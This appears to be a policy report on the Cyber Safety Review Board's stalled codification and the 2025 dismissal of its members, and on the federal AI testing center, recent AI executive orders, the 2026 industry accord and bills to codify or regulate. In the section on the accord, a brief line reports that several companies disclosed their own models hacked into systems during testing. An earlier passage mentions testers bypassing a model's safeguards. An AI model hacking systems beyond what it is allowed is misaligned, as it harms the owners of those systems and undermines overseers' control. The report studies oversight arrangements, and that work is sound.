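On industry members, Herr argued that a Board with no possible conflicts of interest would be too far removed from the systems it investigated to do useful work. He proposed that half the members serve full-time, under a full-time chair appointed by the president, so that there would always be independent votes for a controversial case. Wheeler wanted industry to take part through a formal system that was "helpful but constrained". Both had in mind the practice of the NTSB, whose "party system" brings in industry and labor experts to help with an investigation under the agency's supervision. The party system is probably the best answer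 to the dispute, because it gives investigators the industry's knowledge without giving companies' employees a vote.

The witnesses also disagreed with DHS about secrecy. Wheeler and Herr thought the Board should not receive classified information, and Wheeler warned that requiring clearances would shrink an already small pool of investigators. Senator Richard Blumenthal doubted that the Board could avoid classified material when national defense was at stake. A later brief from Herr's colleagues at the Atlantic Council's DFRLab accepted that the Board would sometimes need classified information and suggested that it write a public version of any classified report.

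### What the senators wanted to know

Only five senators spoke, and four were Democrats. Maggie Hassan asked the hardest question about codification. She counted at least 14 government entities that already conducted similar reviews and asked why this one deserved its own statute. Herr answered that the Board looked for causes rather than blame, was meant to be independent of politics and business, and could revisit old incidents whose importance had become clearer. His point about independence described what he hoped the Board would become more than what it was.

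Blumenthal worried that nobody would act on the Board's advice, since he had seen many excellent NTSB recommendations go unimplemented. Herr suggested requiring two or three key agencies to consider the Board's findings, and DFRLab's brief later proposed that federal agencies reply within 90 days. The DHS draft included neither requirement. Jacky Rosen of Nevada also asked what agencies were doing with the recommendations. Wheeler replied that the first two reviews had mostly told people to install updates and use better login checks, advice the industry already knew.

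Blumenthal also asked whether an executive order could make the Board independent, because "legislation is often so difficult to achieve". Miller was unsure and preferred a statute. He reasoned that Congress holds hearings and consults the people affected, while the drafting of an order is "a little bit more of a black box".

Josh Hawley of Missouri was the only Republican who spoke. He questioned Miller about chatbots that had encouraged people to kill themselves and about the legal immunity of technology companies, and did not mention the Board. Rick Scott of Florida also attended, but the transcript does not list Rand Paul, then the committee's senior Republican, among those present.

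Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the committee, said at the end that it would keep looking at reforms and "perhaps codifying some of the rules". He praised the Board's potential but added that important issues remained.

### Why no statute followed

Congress did not pass a law on the Board, and apparently no member introduced the DHS draft as a bill. No one in Congress seems to have publicly explained why the draft went no further.

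The proposal faced several obstacles. The chairman of the Senate committee did not commit to a bill. The main technology trade group opposed subpoena power, and its member companies could not agree on who should serve. In the spring of 2023, Eric Swalwell of California, the senior Democrat on the House cyber subcommittee, pressed CISA's director for details of the subpoena request, according to *Rep. Swalwell quizzes CISA chief on subpoena power request* (Mitchell, 2023).

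The clearest Republican objection came in March 2025, after DHS had dismissed the Board's members, so it cannot explain what happened in 2023 and 2024. Andrew Garbarino wrote that subpoena power was not appropriate "at this time", especially while concerns about conflicts of interest persisted, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairman Garbarino Urges Trump Administration to Examine Cyber Safety Review Board's Efficacy* (2025). Garbarino thought companies were reluctant to share information with a Board that included their competitors, and that the Biden administration had responded by trying to compel them. His position was similar to Wheeler's. His letter also asked DHS about full-time members and whether subpoena authority would help reviews, according to Ripon Advance's *Garbarino requests report on Cyber Safety Review Board*.

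Other explanations are conjecture. Wheeler expected large technology companies to lobby for a weak Board, and some may have done so privately. Republicans controlled the House, and Paul, who later said he wanted to eliminate CISA, could have slowed a bill in the Senate. Congress may also have felt no urgency, because in 2024 the Board was working and had just published its most influential report.

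DHS released the draft only about 20 months before that Congress ended, and even the uncontroversial bill that created CISA had taken three years. DHS probably hurt the draft's chances further by combining permanence with subpoena power, which was more controversial. A shorter bill could have written the existing Board into law and left subpoenas for later, as Congress had done with CISA.

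## The dismissal of the Board's members in January 2025

On January 20, 2025, the day Trump returned to office, acting Secretary of Homeland Security Benjamine Huffman sent a memo that ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees, effective immediately. Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) quotes his explanation that DHS was committed to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and to putting national security first. Huffman thanked the outgoing members and told them they could reapply.

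Huffman's memo did not name the Cyber Safety Review Board, as TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal* points out. The Board lost its members because the memo covered every advisory committee in DHS, and the department had created the Board as one. Chris Krebs, the CISA director whom Trump fired in 2020, had already resigned from the Board on January 18.

It is unclear whether the memo also removed the federal officials on the Board. Nextgov's sources said that DHS had removed the non-government members. Jeff Greene, who held a seat as a senior CISA official, writes only that the administration dismissed the members (*What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, 2025). The distinction probably made little difference, because Robert Silvers, the chair, and Harry Coker, the national cyber director, were Biden appointees whose government jobs were ending anyway.

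### Whether the dismissals were routine

DHS soon offered a second reason. In a statement to TechTarget, an unnamed senior official said the department would no longer tolerate advisory committees that tried to undermine its mission, "the President's agenda" or Americans' constitutional rights. The official did not say which committees had done this.

Neither reason fits the Board well. The Board had very little staff or money, so dismissing its members could not have saved much. Nobody at DHS has publicly identified anything in its three reviews that undermined the president's agenda. But the second reason fits what else happened that week. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* reported that the White House also told the three Democrats on the federal privacy and civil liberties board to resign or be fired.

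Defenders of the memo said new administrations always choose their own advisers. Mark Green, the Tennessee Republican who then chaired the House Committee on Homeland Security, noted that Biden's CISA director had appointed the Board's members and said the new leadership should decide its future. Annie Fixler of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who wanted the Salt Typhoon investigation to continue, nonetheless told Cybersecurity Dive that replacing members was fairly standard practice.

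The dismissals had a precedent. Alejandro Mayorkas, Biden's Secretary of Homeland Security, dismissed the members of the Homeland Security Advisory Council and appointed new ones, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS Secretary renews Homeland Security Advisory Council* (2025). Huffman, however, dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, not just one.

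Steven Bellovin, a Columbia computer scientist, recalls a different practice in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025). He joined the department's science committee in George W. Bush's second term and stayed into Barack Obama's. He writes that DHS asked members for their party affiliation on a voluntary form so that it could show the committee was balanced, and that one member who wrote "liberal Democrat" was still allowed to serve.

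Brian Harrell, who worked on cybersecurity at DHS in Trump's first term, told Nextgov that the administration needed "ideological synergies" to reduce risks quickly. A president may want that from political appointees, but it is a poor defense of dismissing all the Board's members, because the Board's charter called for choosing them without regard to political affiliation.

Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, the senior Democrat on the House committee, accused Trump of trying to "stack the CSRB with loyalists". DHS has not appointed anyone, so this did not happen. The lack of appointments is also the main weakness of the claim that the dismissals were routine, because an incoming administration that wants its own advisers normally appoints some.

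### The Salt Typhoon review

The Board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, the Chinese campaign against telecommunications networks, since late 2024. The hackers had broken into nine American companies, according to Cybersecurity Dive. AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Lumen were among the victims. The hackers got into the systems that phone companies use to carry out wiretaps for police and intelligence agencies. They also obtained call records and private communications of government officials and of people in both 2024 presidential campaigns. Huffman's memo stopped an inquiry into a campaign whose targets, MeriTalk reported, included President Trump and Vice President JD Vance.

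A dismissed member told Axios that the Salt Typhoon review was in its early stages, and that the Board had needed a few years to work out how to run an investigation. The Microsoft review had taken about seven months from assignment to finished report. At that pace, the Board might have finished the Salt Typhoon review in mid-2025.

The dismissed members' successors would probably have to start again. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who left the Board in spring 2024, told Axios that new members would find notes of the interviews, but in her experience a member had to be in the room to understand a witness well enough to write a report.

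Some critics thought the Board had started its review too early. CyberScoop's *Removal of Cyber Safety Review Board members sparks alarm from cyber pros* reports that JD Work, a professor at the National Defense University, argued that the Board had undercut itself by investigating an active incident when its job was to review incidents afterwards. The hackers were still a problem when the review began. CISA warned in December 2024 that they might still have access to the networks, and AT&T and Verizon did not announce that they had removed the hackers until January 2025.

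Greene, who led the White House team that drafted the 2021 order, largely agrees. He thinks Salt Typhoon clearly deserved a review, but that the Board should not start one during an incident because that distracts the people trying to get the hackers out.

Greene also says victims worried that anything they told CISA while it was helping them would go straight to the Board. He spent much of his time from late fall until he left on January 20 assuring companies that it would not. He was astonished that companies were more comfortable confiding in the FBI and the NSA, which conduct criminal investigations and collect intelligence, than in an agency whose only mission is defense. He suggests that perhaps the biggest mistake in the Board's design was tying it so closely to CISA.

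The Board would also have had to manage conflicts of interest. TechTarget's list of past and then-current members includes Chris Novak, a Verizon executive. If Novak was still serving, he would presumably have had to step aside from a review of Verizon.

These were good reasons to delay the review, or to move the Board out of CISA. Huffman did not give any of them.

### Whether the Board still exists

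The documents fairly clearly show that Huffman's memo ended memberships but left the committees in place. He wrote about the focus of "future committee activities" and invited members to reapply, which makes sense only if the committees would still exist.

DHS used different language when it abolished committees. On February 19, 2025, Trump ordered senior White House staff to identify unnecessary advisory committees within 30 days. In response, Kristi Noem, by then the Secretary, terminated eight DHS bodies effective March 7. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) does not list the Cyber Safety Review Board among them. DHS has never announced that it ended the Board.

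Section 5 of the 2021 order, which required the Secretary to establish the Board, also appears to remain in force. Greene noted in September 2025 that the administration had kept the order while repealing other cyber orders, and took this as a sign that the Board might return. Trump does not appear to have revoked the order since.

The charter is the weak point. The 2023 renewal ran out in September 2025 at the latest, and DHS has announced no extension.

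The Board's charter most likely expired in September 2025, and its legal existence with it. DHS published a notice when Noem renewed the Homeland Security Advisory Council in March 2025, but no such notice is known for the Board. An unpublished extension is still possible, because the Secretary can extend the charter by written determination without public notice. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)* web page still described the Board in the present tense in September 2025, but that is weak evidence of an extension, since agencies often leave old pages up.

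A presidential order still directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to have a Board, but the Board has probably lapsed. Reviving it would take a new decision by the Secretary, a notice in the Federal Register and new members. A Secretary who let it lapse could also claim to be following the order, which left extensions partly to the Secretary's discretion.

### Other committees the memo emptied

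Huffman's memo applied to bodies with different legal foundations, which makes it a useful test of what a statute protects. On January 29, 2025, Gary Peters, then the senior Democrat on the Senate homeland security committee, sent Noem a letter with a table of active DHS advisory committees and the legal authority for each. All 35 committees listed in the letter, which the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) published, lost their members on the same day. The letter lists 20 as created by Congress, four by a president and most of the rest by the department.

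Peters argued that the dismissals would delay work that the law required. One example was the work of a school safety board that Congress had mandated in 2022. According to Education Week (2025), the board had first met only the previous October, and its members included parents of children who died in school shootings.

The body most comparable to the Board is CISA's Cybersecurity Advisory Committee, a panel of up to 35 outside experts who advise the agency's director. By statute, the Secretary "shall establish" the committee (govinfo). Its charter was due to end on May 23, 2025, unless the Secretary renewed it (CISA, 2023).

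DHS does not appear to have refilled the committee. In August 2025, three months after that date, CISA's page on it still presented the May 2023 charter as current and listed no members. There has been no public sign of new members since.

DHS dismissed the members of two cybersecurity panels on the same day, one based on a statute and the other on an executive order, and apparently refilled neither. The statutory committee is in a stronger legal position, because the Secretary presumably must keep it even after its charter expires, and Congress can object that DHS is ignoring the law. But nobody seems to have sued, and the committee can't give advice without members.

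Both panels may be vacant because CISA's director appoints their members, and CISA has had only acting directors since January 2025. An acting director can probably make these appointments but has little incentive to use political capital on them. This is a guess, since DHS has not explained either vacancy.

The AI Safety and Security Board is the comparison most relevant to AI. DHS announced it in April 2024 to advise the Secretary on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure (Department of Homeland Security, 2024). Biden's October 2023 order on AI had called for the board, and Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. The board also lost its members that day, and it was one of the eight bodies Noem ended in March 2025.

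| Body | Legal basis | After the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Safety Review Board | 2021 executive order, still in force | No new members; charter probably expired in September 2025 |
| CISA's Cybersecurity Advisory Committee | Statute | No sign of new members; charter due to expire in May 2025 |
| AI Safety and Security Board | 2023 executive order, since revoked | Noem ended it in March 2025 |
| Homeland Security Advisory Council | Secretary's decision | Noem renewed it in March 2025 |
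| National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee | 1982 executive order | Trump extended it to September 2027 |

The first and third rows suggest why DHS abolished one of the order-based boards and kept the other. Once the AI order was revoked, Noem could end the AI board without contradicting a presidential instruction. Keeping the Cyber Safety Review Board was easier than ending it, which would have meant ignoring section 5 or asking Trump to revoke it.

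The last two rows show that a committee without a statute can survive if the administration wants it. Noem cut the Homeland Security Advisory Council from 40 members to 35 and gave them all three-year terms. The telecommunications committee, which dates from the Reagan administration, was among those Trump continued by an order of September 29, 2025 (reproduced in the U.S. Code). Friedman (2025), in *Trump executive order renews efforts under national security advisory committee*, noted that it had played a significant part in shaping Biden's cyber policy, so an association with Biden was evidently not enough to end a committee.

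Whether Congress had created a body affected whether DHS formally abolished it. Peters's table lists seven of the eight bodies that Noem ended and classes none of them as created by Congress. The one arguable case is the science committee on which Bellovin served. He describes it as created by statute, but the table attributes it to the Secretary's general power under section 871.

### Arguments over reviving the Board

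For a while it seemed DHS would bring the Board back. Troy Edgar, Trump's nominee for deputy secretary, said at a hearing in February 2025 that the department planned to reinstate it "at the right time", according to MeriTalk.

Andrew Garbarino took that as his starting point when he wrote to Noem on March 13, asking her to review the Board's structure before reviving it. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, he complained about conflicts of interest and worried that industry members could "curry favor" with the CISA director to win a seat and then investigate their competitors. He also noted that the order's criteria for a review were broad enough to cover many incidents, yet the Board had skipped the one Biden had assigned. He wanted a revived Board to publish its criteria for choosing cases.

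There is some tension in Rep. Garbarino's letter. MeriTalk's *Rep. Garbarino Wants More Transparent Cyber Safety Review Board* quotes him as saying that the Board lacked the authorities to perform like the NTSB, but he also opposed giving it subpoena power. The two positions are compatible if he wanted the conflicts of interest dealt with first, which seems to be what he meant.

Four Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Ron Wyden, Richard Blumenthal and Elissa Slotkin, wrote to Noem on May 29 asking her to reappoint a Board quickly. They did not propose changes to it. They called the dismissals "particularly confounding" coming from an administration that wanted more private-sector expertise in government. They also pointed out that Tulsi Gabbard, Trump's director of national intelligence, had cited the Board's Microsoft review at a hearing in March (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues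 Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025).

Their letter mistakenly credits the Board with reviewing SolarWinds, even though Wyden had publicly criticized DHS because the Board never did.

Greene proposed the most detailed reforms that September. He argued that the Board should examine specific incidents rather than groups of hackers, as he thought it had done in the Lapsus$ review, and should stay out of cases that others are already studying well. He also wanted it to be able to add temporary voting members, because so many regular members have to recuse themselves. Between reviews, its staff could track whether anyone had acted on its recommendations, as the NTSB's staff do. He suggested moving the staff out of CISA, perhaps to the Office of the National Cyber Director.

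He also wanted the administration to give the Board a limited power to compel cooperation, with approval from officials outside the Board, though only Congress could have granted it subpoena power. He thought companies would resist less if they knew the Board could compel them to cooperate.

The two sides disagreed less than it appears from their letters. Garbarino and Greene both wanted published criteria for choosing cases. Greene and Bellovin both wanted the Board to be more independent, and Garbarino complained that it lacked independence. DHS could have written most of these changes into a new charter without legislation, so disputes over the Board's design do not explain why its seats stayed empty.

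The administration's opinion of CISA may be a better explanation. Noem told senators at her confirmation hearing that the agency had gone "far off mission" and should be smaller, TechTarget reported. She was not referring to the Board in particular, but CISA managed and funded it, and an administration that was shrinking CISA had little reason to rebuild a minor part of its work. Or perhaps no senior official ever made a decision.

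By late November 2026, DHS still had not announced any new members, and the Board's supporters had largely turned to Congress. Lauren Zabierek, who used to work at CISA, told Hanson she hoped Congress would authorize and fund the Board. Silvers, the Board's former chair, said many people in cybersecurity hoped the new Congress would take up a bipartisan bill to require such reviews.

### What the public knows about Salt Typhoon

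The government has published useful material on Salt Typhoon without the Board. The joint warning from CISA, the NSA and the FBI in August 2025 was meant to help network operators find the hackers and keep them out. It did not cover how each phone company had failed or why the companies' defenses had missed the intrusion for so long.

The four senators said they still lacked a root-cause analysis of each successful break-in, followed by recommendations for the whole sector. No federal body appears to have published one. The Board might not have managed it either, since it could not compel the nine companies to explain their failures, and some of them were already nervous about talking to CISA. But it had obtained that kind of detail from Microsoft, and no one else in government had the same job.

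Congress has started to respond without such an analysis. In September 2026, Warner and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced a telecommunications security bill that would set up a group from government and industry to write voluntary best practices (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). As the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, Warner may well know more about the intrusions than the public does, but most of the people who would have to judge whether the new practices address the right weaknesses do not have that advantage.

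## The government's AI testing center

The Commerce Department runs a center that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, usually before companies release them. Like the Cyber Safety Review Board, it has no statute of its own. It still has staff, unlike the Board, and still tests models, but by November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its findings.

The center began in November 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI). It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. It has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards.

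### How the institute outlived Biden's order

On October 30, 2023, Biden signed an executive order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It directed NIST to write guidelines for testing AI models and required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their own safety tests. The order did not mention an AI Safety Institute, which Vice President Kamala Harris announced two days later. The Commerce Department set up the institute within NIST on its own authority, so it was an order-based body that depended on a department's decision, not directly on the president's order.

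Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, which ended the companies' duty to report test results (PPC Land, 2026). The AI Safety and Security Board at DHS, which the order had called for, closed soon afterwards. The institute continued because revoking the order did not undo the department's decision to create it.

NIST's own statutes also helped the institute. Congress created NIST's predecessor in 1901, and the defense law of January 2021, which also strengthened CISA, directed NIST to develop standards and measurements for AI. Testing AI models fits easily within those duties, so the institute did not need a presidential order to justify its work. It could also draw on NIST's annual appropriation, career scientists and reputation with industry.

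But the new administration did not have to keep the institute. Three days after the revocation, a second Trump order directed officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could have closed the institute with a memo. He kept it, probably because the administration had a use for it.

In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI, dropping the word "safety", and complained that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center would now be the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing, and it would pay more attention to foreign models. That September it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable than the leading American models and much easier to hijack with malicious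 instructions.

The testing continued much as before. NIST's statutes protected the center's authority to test but did not stop a Secretary from changing its name and priorities without asking Congress.

### What the center tests

The center tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024. In May 2026 the center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The new agreements cover research on AI security and testing before and after a model's public release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

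The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) writes that the center focuses on national security risks, mainly from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Testers give a model tasks that would help an attacker, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and measure how well it does.

Developers may give the center a version of a model with some or all of its safeguards removed. Safeguards make a model refuse dangerous requests, so a test of the normal version partly measures the refusals. Testing the model without safeguards shows what it could do if someone got past them. In a joint evaluation of an Anthropic model published in November 2024, testers from the institute and its British counterpart got around the built-in safeguards in most of their attempts.

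The center cannot make a company sign an agreement, hand over a model, wait for the results or fix what the testers find, and it cannot block a release. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that under Trump the testing has measured what models can do without restricting them.

This weakness may also be why companies cooperate. A company has good reason to be wary of giving a model without safeguards to an agency that could fine it, just as some hacking victims hesitated to confide in CISA.

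### The June 2026 order

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that he had called off the release of another version more than a week earlier. The earlier draft would have sought 90 days of access to advanced models before release, and the final order asks for 30, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

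Much of the order concerns defending government networks and finding software flaws. Section 3 deals with new AI models. It gave officials from the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model"
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
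- help the government choose the partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early

The NSA's director decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. A model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered, although the center tests for that risk. Under the order, section 3 cannot be read as authorizing a mandatory license or government approval before release.

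Trump's order only partly restores the safety review he abolished 17 months earlier, though PPC Land calls it a full circle. Biden's order required companies to report on their models, while Trump's makes participation voluntary and covers fewer risks.

The order does not mention the center. It required the framework's designers to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, but only as one of several officials. It does not require the NSA's director to consult NIST about which models to cover. Davis Wright Tremaine thought the government might still build on the center's evaluations, because the center has so much of the relevant expertise.

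The administration finished the framework by August 3, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), but the White House official who confirmed this gave no details. In October, Johnson reported that the administration had reached an agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies but had still not published it. Johnson also described the center as the administration's main body for testing AI models, which is compatible with the June order if the NSA sets the threshold and the center does much of the testing. Outsiders cannot check that division of labor, or what the companies promised, without seeing the framework.

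### The September accord and the new name

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which had agreed to government testing in May, did not sign.

The two-page accord asks companies that train and deploy the most advanced models to set up four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

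1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and after release.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

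The controls should also keep models from hacking into systems, after several companies disclosed that their own models had done so during testing.

The accord created no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) quotes him comparing it to a constitution. The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

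None of the four layers gives the center a role. A company could ask the center to be its outside evaluator, but it could also hire a private one. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, which is close to NIST's usual job.

A company also has considerable control over a private evaluator. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Congress in September that OpenAI had invited METR to investigate an incident at OpenAI. He also said that OpenAI tightly controls who can examine its unreleased models. METR can publish some of its findings, such as those about potentially catastrophic risks, but nondisclosure agreements cover others. The center also depends on companies for access, but they do not pay its staff or choose its director.

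Trump signed an executive order the same day, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that directs federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". It applies to official documents, websites and reports but leaves existing laws unchanged (Free Press Journal, *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'*, 2026). It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). The order contains no requests or requirements for companies. The center had its new name by mid-October, presumably because of the order.

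### The center in November 2026

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November 8, gives the fullest account of the center's condition. The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The administration hired a director in April and fired them within days. The successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then.

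The center has also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The June order may be part of the reason, since the government now measures cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark. But the center had also published work on other subjects, and the administration does not appear to have explained the change.

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the center to report to it informally. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the center. An informal arrangement needs no order or notice to Congress, so there may be no document that would confirm it.

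Critics fear that the White House could politicize the center's judgments on matters such as bioweapons, or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy on AI. The administration's ties to the industry give the critics some reason for concern. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the accord, gave $25 million with his wife in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, the Straits Times reported.

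Nobody has shown that an official altered or suppressed a particular finding. But people outside the government could hardly tell if one had, because the center no longer publishes the evaluations they would need to see. The White House arrangement probably did not cause the center to stop publishing them, since Congress was already asking about unpublished reports in August and the arrangement seems to be more recent.

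Others think the center could gain from being closer to Trump, perhaps including more money. This is plausible, because the June order gave the important jobs to the NSA, the Treasury and CISA, and the accord left the center out, so an ally in the White House could help it. OpenAI, one of the companies the center tests, has also urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

There was little sign of this by November. When the Associated Press asked about the center, the White House instead pointed to Trump's Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers. Trump had announced the force in early October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). He had also said in September that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. The center might compete with these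 newer bodies for the president's attention. The center's next budget request should be better evidence of its standing than its access to the White House.

The center's independence was also limited before 2026, because the Commerce Secretary could always have changed its leader, priorities or publication policy. Its place in NIST protected it mostly through a professional custom of leaving technical judgments to technical staff, which a determined administration could easily ignore.

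Two senators want a larger center. On October 13, Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote to Trump's AI adviser, Jay Clayton, and his science policy chief, Michael Kratsios. They asked that the center lead the development of measurable safety standards and become a federal testing site alongside the national laboratories. They also want universities and qualified outside evaluators to be able to test models. The administration could do most of this without a new law, but it would probably need more than $10 million a year.

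### Obernolte's bill to codify the center

On June 25, 2026, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the center in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). For fiscal 2026, Congress had appropriated "up to" $10 million for the center, with no minimum.

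Obernolte thought the funding in his own bill was "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year but withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, supported more funding but did not want the amount to endanger the bill's progress.

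The bill had not become law by November, when the center still had a different name and no statute. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Obernolte was also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader draft that would codify the center and override many state AI laws. Overriding state laws is much more controversial than codifying the center. A larger package had already delayed the bill that created CISA.

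The table sets the center's troubles against what codification could do about them.

| Trouble | Would codifying the center fix it? |
|---|---|
| A Commerce Secretary could close it alone | Yes |
| It has only $10 million a year | Partly. The bill authorizes twice as much, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money |
| It has no permanent director | No. The administration would still have to choose one and keep them |
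| It has stopped publishing reports | Only if the final text requires publication |
| Its staff informally report to the White House | Probably not |
| Companies can refuse testing | Not by itself |

The bill would prevent a Secretary from closing the center, which none has tried to do. That protection is still worthwhile because a Secretary could close the center much faster than Congress could pass a law to save it. But the center lost two directors and stopped publishing even though its legal existence was never in question.

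Congress could require the center to publish a summary of each evaluation, with exceptions for classified material and trade secrets. This might deter some companies from volunteering their models, and the administration could abuse the exceptions, but Congress could at least point to a specific legal duty if reports stopped appearing. Funding is harder to fix, because even $20 million would be only about a quarter of the budget of the center's British counterpart.

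### Warner's AI Risk Board

Senator Mark Warner, who had pressed DHS to refill the Cyber Safety Review Board, introduced a more demanding bill in July 2026. His Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026 would create an AI Risk Board within NIST and require companies to give the government access to their most capable models before release.

The new board would develop a process for deciding which capabilities pose a serious risk, and write best practices on subjects such as protecting models from theft, judging risks from employees and funding safety research. It would not test models or investigate failures. The Secretary of Commerce, the Treasury Secretary and the directors of NIST, CISA and the NSA would each choose at least one member. The Commerce Secretary would add outside experts, including some from AI companies.

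Warner's design avoids some of the weaknesses of the Cyber Safety Review Board. Members would have to disclose relevant financial ties publicly and could not vote on matters that would directly benefit them or their employers. They would elect their own chair. When a seat fell vacant midterm, the chair would nominate a replacement and the members would vote on the nominee, so the board would not have to wait for a Secretary to act.

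This would not have helped in January 2025, when DHS dismissed the whole board at once, leaving no chair to nominate new members and no one to vote on them. The bill lists breaking the conflict-of-interest policy and failing to get a security clearance as grounds for removal, but it does not forbid the Secretary from dismissing members for other reasons.

The section that creates the board does not say how long the board will last, but it applies the Federal Advisory Committee Act to the board's work. Under that act, committees end after two years by default. The bill's three-year terms imply that Warner wants the board to last longer, and the bill could make this clear by stating the board's duration.

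The bill would replace voluntary access to models, as under the June order, with a legal duty:

| | June 2026 order | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Voluntary, for up to 30 days | Mandatory, at least 21 days ahead |
| Risks covered | Cyber capabilities | National security, economic security, and public health or safety |
| What the company provides | Access on terms that protect its secrets | The model's weights and the software needed to run it |
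| Who receives the model | The federal government | The NSA's AI Security Center |
| Role of NIST | Officials consult its director | Hosts the board, keeps a public-model registry and refers violations to the Attorney General |
| Penalty for refusing | None | At least $100,000 a day |

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. Giving the government the weights would let it test the model thoroughly, but would also give spies another place to steal them from. Companies would probably resist this part of the bill most.

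The fine is small by comparison. At the minimum rate, a company that kept an untested model on sale for a year would owe $36.5 million. It would first get a warning and seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. Courts might also struggle with the wording, because it penalizes a company for each day a model is available without the company "having obtained the voluntary security guidance" from the NSA, even though that guidance is described as voluntary.

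The bill also directs the NSA to use resources provided under section 5.2 of Biden's 2023 AI order, which Trump revoked 18 months before Warner introduced the bill. That section launched a pilot program to give researchers access to computing power and data. The program continued after Trump revoked the order, so the provision might still work. The House science committee voted 29–0 to codify the program on the same day it approved the center's bill.

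The testing provisions do not mention the Commerce center. If Congress passed both Warner's bill and Obernolte's, the NSA would have a legal right to examine new models, while the center would be established in law but still depend on companies' permission. Warner's choice of the NSA has practical advantages, since the agency has far more money and more experience with secrets. But it publishes very little, so the public might learn even less about dangerous models than it does now.

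### Proposals for a regulator in the Commerce Department

Three newer proposals would go further by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department for the most advanced AI. Each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None had become law by early December 2026.

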